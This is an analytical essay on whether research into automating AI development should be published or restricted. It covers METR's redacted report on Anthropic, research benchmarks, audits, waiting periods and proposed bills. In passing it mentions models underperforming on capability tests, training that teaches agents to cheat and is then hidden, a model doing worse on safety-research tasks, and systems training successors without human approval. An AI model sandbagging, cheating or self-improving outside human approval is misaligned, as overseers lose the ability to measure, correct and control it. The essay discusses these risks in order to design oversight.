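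Vetted release gives the full scaffold only to chosen evaluators and safety researchers. It keeps most of the benefit of outside scrutiny without spreading the code to everyone at once. But a university group may lack both the staff to choose recipients and the security to prevent a leak. If vetting became normal, it could also favor well-connected institutions over unknown researchers with good ideas.

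For ordinary scaffolds, the drawbacks of these precautions outweigh the benefits, because others can copy the design in days. Controls on the model are more useful. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by applying protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, in case someone later improves it with a scaffold. A developer that tests a model only in its own scaffold, and sets its limits to match those results exactly, has no such buffer.

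Vetted release is most useful for a scaffold with a new method that clearly improves research judgment. A few months of restricted access would let evaluators test the scaffold with the strongest models before anyone else could, as long as its developers also delayed publishing the method.

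## What should be published about automating AI research?

Knowledge about automating AI research can spread even when the software stays private. Google kept AlphaEvolve's code private in 2025, but its published description was enough for an outside developer to build an imitation within a week. Research on automation produces three main kinds of knowledge. Rival companies can directly use methods that improve research agents to speed up their own work. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research mostly show outsiders how fast a company is already going. Tests of research skill show how close AI systems are to doing research alone, but developers can also train their systems on them.

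### Publication when the danger is speed

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. He worried about the period when advanced AI is close, because shared science and code help rivals catch up, and a leader with rivals close behind may feel unable to take any safety measure that slows it down. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both periods.

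This argument applies well to acceleration because it doesn't depend on misuse. A laboratory acting alone can delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead. If a laboratory with a six-month lead publishes a method that saves its rivals four months, it can then pause for at most two months without falling behind.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, how well they can use it, and whether defenders can find and deploy a fix. Publishing a software flaw often favors defense because the developer can patch it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that their field works the same way.

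Faster AI progress can be dangerous even if nobody uses the research maliciously. The readers who could do most with a better way to train research agents are skilled employees of well-known companies, who would use it as its inventors intended, so vetting readers for bad intentions would let all of them through. Faster progress would still leave less time for defenses such as new laws and better alignment research.

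Asking who gains more is still useful, though. A laboratory with thousands of chips can do a lot with a better training method, while a regulator can do almost nothing with it. Measurements are generally more useful to the regulator. If a regulator learns that a company's progress has doubled, it has a reason to act sooner, but a rival who learns this still doesn't know how to double its own. The rival might try harder or raise money more easily, so publishing measurements carries some risk.

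The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and to routinely discuss its possible consequences. It asked research managers to review those consequences early and to praise people who identify harmful ones. It suggested that conferences and journals consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

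Reviewing papers one at a time works best when a single paper can do visible harm, such as one that explains how to forge voices. But acceleration can build up from many small contributions. If each of 100 papers made AI progress 0.5% faster, a reviewer could reasonably approve each one, but together they would make it about 65% faster. Reviewers also usually treat a saving in compute as a reason to accept a paper. Early review is probably the most useful of the six recommendations here, because researchers can still choose another project before they have a result to hide.

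### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's progress had roughly doubled, is the clearest case of a conflict over publishing measurements. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

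According to METR's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The report's evidence included the history of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents over time, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. The public version contains METR's conclusions and some of its measurements, but not its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

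Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still assessing the decision.

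The road-map argument is good when the evidence points to particular methods. Suppose a rival has 20 promising ideas for speeding up its research, each takes a month to test, and only two work. Testing them in random order, the rival would need 14 months on average to find both. A sentence in METR's report naming those two would cut this to two months, even without technical details.

The argument is weaker for overall rates, such as how quickly a company's algorithms are improving, because a rival learns much less from a rate alone than from a list of successful methods. Rates could still help a rival somewhat. For instance, if spending on agents rose sharply just before progress sped up, the rival might copy the spending. The argument is also weaker for older evidence. If rivals usually catch up within a year, evidence older than that would no longer help them much, but it would still help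 outsiders judge whether METR had interpreted the data correctly.

The same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have removed if acceleration had been its only concern. They can partly check a company's reasons for redacting by seeing whether it shows the evidence to people who don't build AI. Anthropic showed METR most of what METR asked for, which supports McCandlish's account.

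Infobae reports that METR acknowledges its report does not make the evidence transparent, and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Additional readers are especially valuable when the evidence is this ambiguous, because they may notice an interpretation that the first group missed.

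Anthropic was probably right to withhold anything that identified a successful method. Its case for withholding most of the best evidence is much less convincing, at least unless it explains why publishing ranges, delaying the figures or involving a second independent team would not have been enough.

### Showing the evidence to auditors or governments

Limited disclosure is already common. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, including trends in their pace of progress, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In a review published that March, METR (2026) commented on Anthropic's planned redactions to the public version of a report on sabotage by its models. An auditor who has read both versions can warn readers if the public one is misleading.

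METR did this with Anthropic's August Risk Report. The private version expressed less confidence than the public one that the speed-up was below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without an auditor, the public would not have known that the versions differed.

Anthropic has since made this kind of access more formal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It gives evaluators deep access instead and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels:

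| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second |

Six METR employees have access at the third level, with office space and company hardware, but they can't see model architecture or customer data. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and can require only "narrowly defined" redactions. These terms are better than those of the acceleration assessment, which McCandlish describes as a separate project. But the better terms might not have changed that assessment's outcome, since Anthropic could present anything that might help its competitors as a narrow category.

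The companies still choose their auditors. NDTV cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR takes no payment for its work, but it depends on the companies for access. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access, so none of them can yet check METR's reading of the most sensitive evidence. Giving a second team the same access would partly solve this without revealing anything to competitors.

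AI evaluation also differs from financial auditing, in which auditors check accounts against established rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken people's control over them. Companies don't make standardized claims about this that someone could verify, so an evaluator has to decide what the evidence means. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Private audits are therefore a poor permanent substitute for public evidence, even if the auditors are excellent.

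Governments can do more than auditors because they can require a company to act. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if that is what it takes to get the report. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to see the full report. However, officials could leak the report, or pass its methods to a company or military program they wanted to speed up. To decide when to act, a government mostly needs to know how fast progress is and how much of it comes from AI. It could require companies to report these figures without asking for their methods.

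### Tests of research skill

RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench are all public. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. It divides the work into 8,316 separately graded items, and the release includes an AI system to grade them.

There is good evidence that people use these tests to watch for danger. OpenAI said it released MLE-bench partly to make the risk of acceleration at AI companies more transparent, and it has since used MLE-bench and PaperBench to assess new models before release. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined RE-Bench with two other sets of tasks to create its original measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR has used that measure to track AI progress over several years, which no single test could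 do because models soon reach the top score.

There is also evidence that developers use benchmarks to improve AI systems. The small model that beat GPT-4o on 9 of 12 machine-learning tasks was trained with reinforcement learning on tasks from MLE-bench. Scaffold developers also compete for the best MLE-bench score, which nearly quadrupled in 16 months, partly because language models improved.

Publishing tests like these three probably speeds up the leading companies very little. There is no public evidence that a leading company has trained its main models on any of them, and the companies have little need to. One employee could already use internal tools to generate around a thousand research environments, while RE-Bench has seven problems. The competitions in MLE-bench were public long before OpenAI collected them.

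The more likely harm is that the tests stop being informative. If a model has practiced on a test, its score may rise without its ability to do other research improving much, and people may raise a false alarm. Later they may dismiss a real advance because they assume the model has seen the answers. Tests also become too easy to measure further improvement. Benzinga (2026) reports that this happened to Anthropic's most concrete tests, which made the company less confident in its estimate of how much AI speeds up its research.

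Developers can protect a test by publishing only some of its tasks. Suppose a test has 20 public and 80 private tasks of similar difficulty, and a model solves 80% of the public ones but 50% of the private ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the model was probably trained on the public tasks or very similar ones.

Anthropic keeps its own AI research tests private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's February Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including these tests, and that METR saw only some of it. Private tests are harder to train on, but outsiders can't judge their quality. If an independent organization held the tasks and published the scores, someone outside the company could judge the tests, and they would remain hard to train on as long as the tasks stayed secret.

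The hardest decision would be whether to publish a reliable automatic test of research judgment, which does not yet exist. Such a test would give the best warning that full automation was near. But a laboratory could also immediately use it to train research agents on open-ended work, for which they have lacked a score. The test's developers should publish its results but keep the grader private.

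### Norms in practice

The strongest existing norm is secrecy at the laboratories. OpenAI left the model's size, training compute, data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety, much as McCandlish did three years later. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It does publish some measurements of its own speed-up, such as the eightfold rise in code, but the companies decide which figures the public sees.

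Conferences also have rules, but these barely address the risk of speeding up AI progress. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and it moved to a checklist the following year. Its ethics reviewers look at papers that other reviewers flag, mainly for concerns such as privacy, discrimination and misuse. The rules don't require anyone to show that a paper on self-improving agents won't make AI progress too fast.

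Some alignment groups have gone further. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most new research results private by default, partly to avoid helping capabilities research. In 2022 Conjecture, a London start-up, published a policy that sorts projects into secret, private and public ones. These policies bind only the groups that adopt them, and they have drawbacks. The Institute said in 2020 that its main new research directions had made limited progress. Secrecy may not have been the reason, but it kept outside researchers from finding mistakes in the work or continuing it.

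Most other ideas are still proposals, including a separate review process for risky papers, a congressional subpoena, and mandatory reporting of AI's effect on research. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessments be published promptly, and be open about redactions. Anthropic has adopted part of this proposal for one evaluator.

Secrecy about capabilities can also hide safety findings. A person familiar with the talks between companies and evaluators told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks. For example, if a training method makes agents more capable but also teaches them to cheat, a company that keeps the method secret may also hide evidence of the cheating.

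Companies can often publish safety-relevant findings about a model without revealing the methods behind it. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks that looked like safety research, but it didn't explain how to train such a model. Researchers who used Astra could then switch to another model instead of concluding that their ideas had failed. The disclosure did almost nothing to help competitors automate research faster. Bostrom's case for openness about safety is strongest for findings of this kind, and companies should publish them even when they keep their methods secret.

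## Can this work be defined sharply enough to restrict?

A government that considered automation research especially dangerous would still have to say what counts as automation research, in terms an inspector could apply. A rule on the whole category would also catch ordinary work on coding and reasoning, since the two overlap so much. A narrower rule might avoid this. Its drafters would need to decide what to do about cases like these:

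- **Coding assistant:** engineers at a laboratory use an AI assistant to write and debug training code.
- **University agent:** a research group leaves an agent to tune a small model overnight on one chip.
- **Experiment-choosing agents:** agents at a leading laboratory choose the experiments for its next frontier model (one of the most advanced), and a researcher approves them in batches.
- **Unapproved successor:** a system designs and trains its own successor without anyone's approval.

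### Routine development and self-improvement

The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, is trying to draw this line. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations makes sense because the same model can be an assistant in one setup and an unsupervised researcher in another. But the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page reports "no consensus" on what oversight of self-improving systems should look like.

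The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues also classifies activity related to self-improvement. It distinguishes automating parts of research from setting a research agenda or designing a successor.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* makes a similar distinction between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Its author, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, supports laws against giving up human control and opposes a ban on weak recursion. The essay classifies what METR found at Anthropic as only weak recursion, because people probably still specify most of the tasks.

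Under any of these distinctions, the coding assistant is routine and a rule should prevent the unapproved successor. The university agent is harder to classify. Nobody approves its overnight experiments, so it may have less supervision than the agents at the laboratory, and if it edits its own scaffold, it is literally improving itself. It does little harm mainly because its scale is small, so a rule also needs some measure of scale.

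The experiment-choosing agents are harder to classify. People set the overall goal and approve the experiments, so this formally counts as weak recursion. But if the agents propose every experiment and the researcher approves nearly all of them, the researcher contributes very little. Hyperdimensional calls for people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", and an inspector would have to determine whether they had.

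### What a rule could attach to

A rule could restrict research by its purpose, which an inspector could check by reading project plans and budgets and interviewing staff. Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind for itself on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at developing future models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that safety work is exempt. Companies could evade a purpose rule by relabelling projects. A team that trains an agent to plan experiments can say it is building a better coding product, and this may even be true. A purpose rule would also stop people from building automated alignment researchers unless it exempted safety work, but an exempt project could still produce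 methods that speed up capabilities research.

A restriction could be based on **the model's measured skill**. Evaluators can test a model before its developer puts it to work, which is easier than establishing a motive. But a model can underperform on the test, and a better scaffold can raise its skill afterward. A skill threshold would also cover a lot of useful software. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of the risk, which concerns misuse of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", and ordinary coding assistants already fit that description.

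**The share of work automated** depends heavily on what the company counts. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026 but led only 26% of its research and development in August, so a 50% limit would apply on one measure but not the other. Companies could also change the share by dividing up tasks differently. If a project has 90 one-hour tasks and 10 tasks of 21 hours each, and AI does all the short ones, it has done 90% of the tasks but only 30% of the hours. A limit would also discourage harmless automation, such as routine security checks. The share is more useful in reports, where a regulator can track it over time using one fixed definition.

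**The compute given to agents.** Companies already keep records of how they use their chips, and a compute limit can easily exempt small projects. A bill before Congress, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. If the university's chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100 five-minute experiments use 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/330,000 of that threshold. However, a laboratory could run 1,000 experiments of 10²² operations each without any reaching the limit. A cap on agents' monthly total would close this gap, but inspectors would need detailed logs to tell agents' experiments from everything else on the same chips. The cap would also restrict large safety studies run by agents.

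**The removal of human approval.** *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* cites a red line that international scientists have proposed against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval. Inspectors could check whether a system can start a training run without a person's authorization. Developers could evade the rule by approving proposals without reviewing them. Someone who approves 200 proposals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* suggests following financial regulation, which has long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. A named supervisor has a reason to read the proposals, though reading them won't help if the supervisor no longer understands them. Requiring approval would interrupt little useful work apart from small unattended experiments.

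Each rule would catch different cases:

| Rule based on | Coding assistant | University agent | Experiment-choosing agents | Unapproved successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured skill | Probably | Depends on its model | Yes | Yes |
| Share automated | Yes, if code counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute given to agents | Only if running the assistant counts | No | Yes | Yes, if large |
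| No human approval | No | Yes | Only if the approval is a formality | Yes |

The best option is probably a rule that combines compute and approval. Above a certain amount of compute, no system may start training a successor or change its own research process unless a named person has reviewed the plan. This rule would allow the coding assistant and the university agent but prohibit the unapproved successor. Deciding how much review is enough for the agents that choose experiments would still take judgment. The rule also wouldn't prevent fast progress under proper supervision, which is the main danger for those who worry about speed.

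### Reports and resident inspectors

Reporting can work with a vague definition, because reporting too much only takes a company some extra time, whereas an overly broad ban stops useful research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to send standardized reports to governments and outside auditors. These could cover how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. They could also describe how a company decides to expand its internal use of a new system. Existing mandatory reporting either covers internal research use inadequately or doesn't specify what to measure.

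Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, as American regulators do in nuclear power and banking. They would apply the strictest requirements to companies at the frontier of AI research ability or above a set threshold, and admit that choosing the threshold involves trade-offs. Hyperdimensional also supports embedded evaluators, so some people who disagree about restricting the research itself agree on this proposal.

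Governments could go further and limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Chan and colleagues want them to prepare for this by developing ways to verify compliance and to pause particular research workloads in data centers. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of leading AI companies similarly asked for an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated research. Neither proposal requires deciding now exactly when to use the tools.

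### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out a three-step plan. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

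The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that it would apply to models with significantly higher capabilities, and that a qualified agency could extend it substantially. People would have time to study a model before it helped build the next one. The rule would still restrict research by its purpose, but only temporarily, so misclassifying a project would do less harm than under a permanent ban. A company could try to avoid the waiting period by making many small updates, none of which counts as significant.

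Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of accelerating progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are much shorter than the "even an extra year or two" that Amodei had described as beneficial in September.

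The reason is that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. Work that takes 60 days with the old model would take 50 with the new one, so each 60-day wait delays research by 10 days. Over twelve generations of models, the delay would total 120 days. Gould and Bostock's figures come from a single forecasting model, but their basic point holds whenever successive models are close in ability. Longer waits or larger jumps between models would increase the delay.

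### Forethought's limit on dangerous abilities

Forethought would leave most AI development to companies and give an international project a monopoly on the most dangerous part. The monopoly would cover training runs that exceed a compute threshold and are meant to produce AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies. Governments would subsidize helpful AI abilities such as forecasting and policy analysis. Forethought expects countries outside the project to have less reason to race if they can share in these benefits.

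In one version, a permission system, a company would need permission for any run above the threshold, and would have to accept oversight and agree not to try to improve the automation of AI research. The other version, a prohibition, would require no permission but would make it illegal to produce a model above the threshold that meaningfully improved this automation. Forethought calls the permission system more restrictive and the prohibition riskier. For a general coding model, though, the prohibition might be stricter, because making the model could be illegal even if its developer never intended to automate research.

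A reader of the note objected that the line would be hard to draw. The note already contained a partial answer, which is that financial fraud is illegal even though no law specifies every form of it. This is a good reply to the demand for a perfect definition. But courts have clarified what counts as fraud through many cases, usually after the damage was done, and there might not be time for that with self-improving AI.

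Forethought thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies could afford such runs. Inspectors could audit models during training, and violators could lose the right to train AI or go to prison. Forethought also expects companies to have little incentive to cheat, since they could still profit from AI that cannot do AI research. That seems doubtful in 2026, when the agents speeding up Anthropic's research are also commercial coding products. Forethought worries, too, that outsiders could modify permitted models to give them prohibited abilities.

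### Outright prohibition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or can destroy or disempower humanity, and would restrict systems that could help create such AI. According to The Standard, the bill would pause the training and modification of systems above the 10²⁵ threshold until a new federal department was fully staffed and had made safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says companies would then need government authorization to develop qualifying models, and that some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

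The pause would not affect the university agent, and it would stop the training of an unapproved successor above the threshold. The experiment-choosing agents could still run small experiments, but their laboratory couldn't train the frontier model. Engineers could apparently keep using a released version of the coding assistant, but if the pause had no exceptions, the developer couldn't retrain it even to fix a safety problem. The phrase "systems that could help create" superintelligence could also cover almost any good coding model.

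Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill aimed more directly at automated research, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *Civilizational extinction risk*, reports that it would ban self-improving AI while the federal government has no safeguards in place, and would introduce criminal penalties. The bill's reach would depend on how it defines self-improvement, since some companies use the term for any contribution by AI and others only for full autonomy.

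None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes American legislation as largely stalled, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a special committee to deal with automated AI research. President Trump could still resist a bill, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. There is no sign that any government adopted a binding limit on automation research between October and early December 2026. The clearest new limit from those months is Anthropic's own waiting period, which the company can change at will.

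### Foreign rivals and incumbents

Many critics expect restrictions to fail because rivals abroad would ignore them. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says that a pause is "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk would never slow down even if China were not a factor. A binding law would constrain Musk's American company, but not China.

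How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If so, the United States could impose a 60-day waiting period alone and lose about four months of that lead, assuming Gould and Bostock are right and Chinese progress doesn't depend on American models. A delay of a year or two would use up the whole lead, so it would require an agreement with China and a way to check that both sides kept it. In June, Anthropic suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details. Inspectors can count missiles, whereas a data center doing restricted research may look the same from outside as one serving customers.

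The other common objection is that rules would protect the companies already in the lead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued in reply to Amodei that regulating laboratories that can afford many lawyers lets these incumbents write the rules and keep others out. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

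This objection is strongest against licensing, because officials decide who may train a large model and an established company can more easily afford the application. A compute threshold spares small companies until they try to compete at the frontier, which is when a new rival would matter most to the incumbents. A fixed waiting period gives officials less room for favoritism. If it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, it might help competitors, who could keep using their latest models while the leader waited. The agency's power to extend the wait would bring back some of the risk of favoritism, unless the law required extensions to apply equally to everyone.
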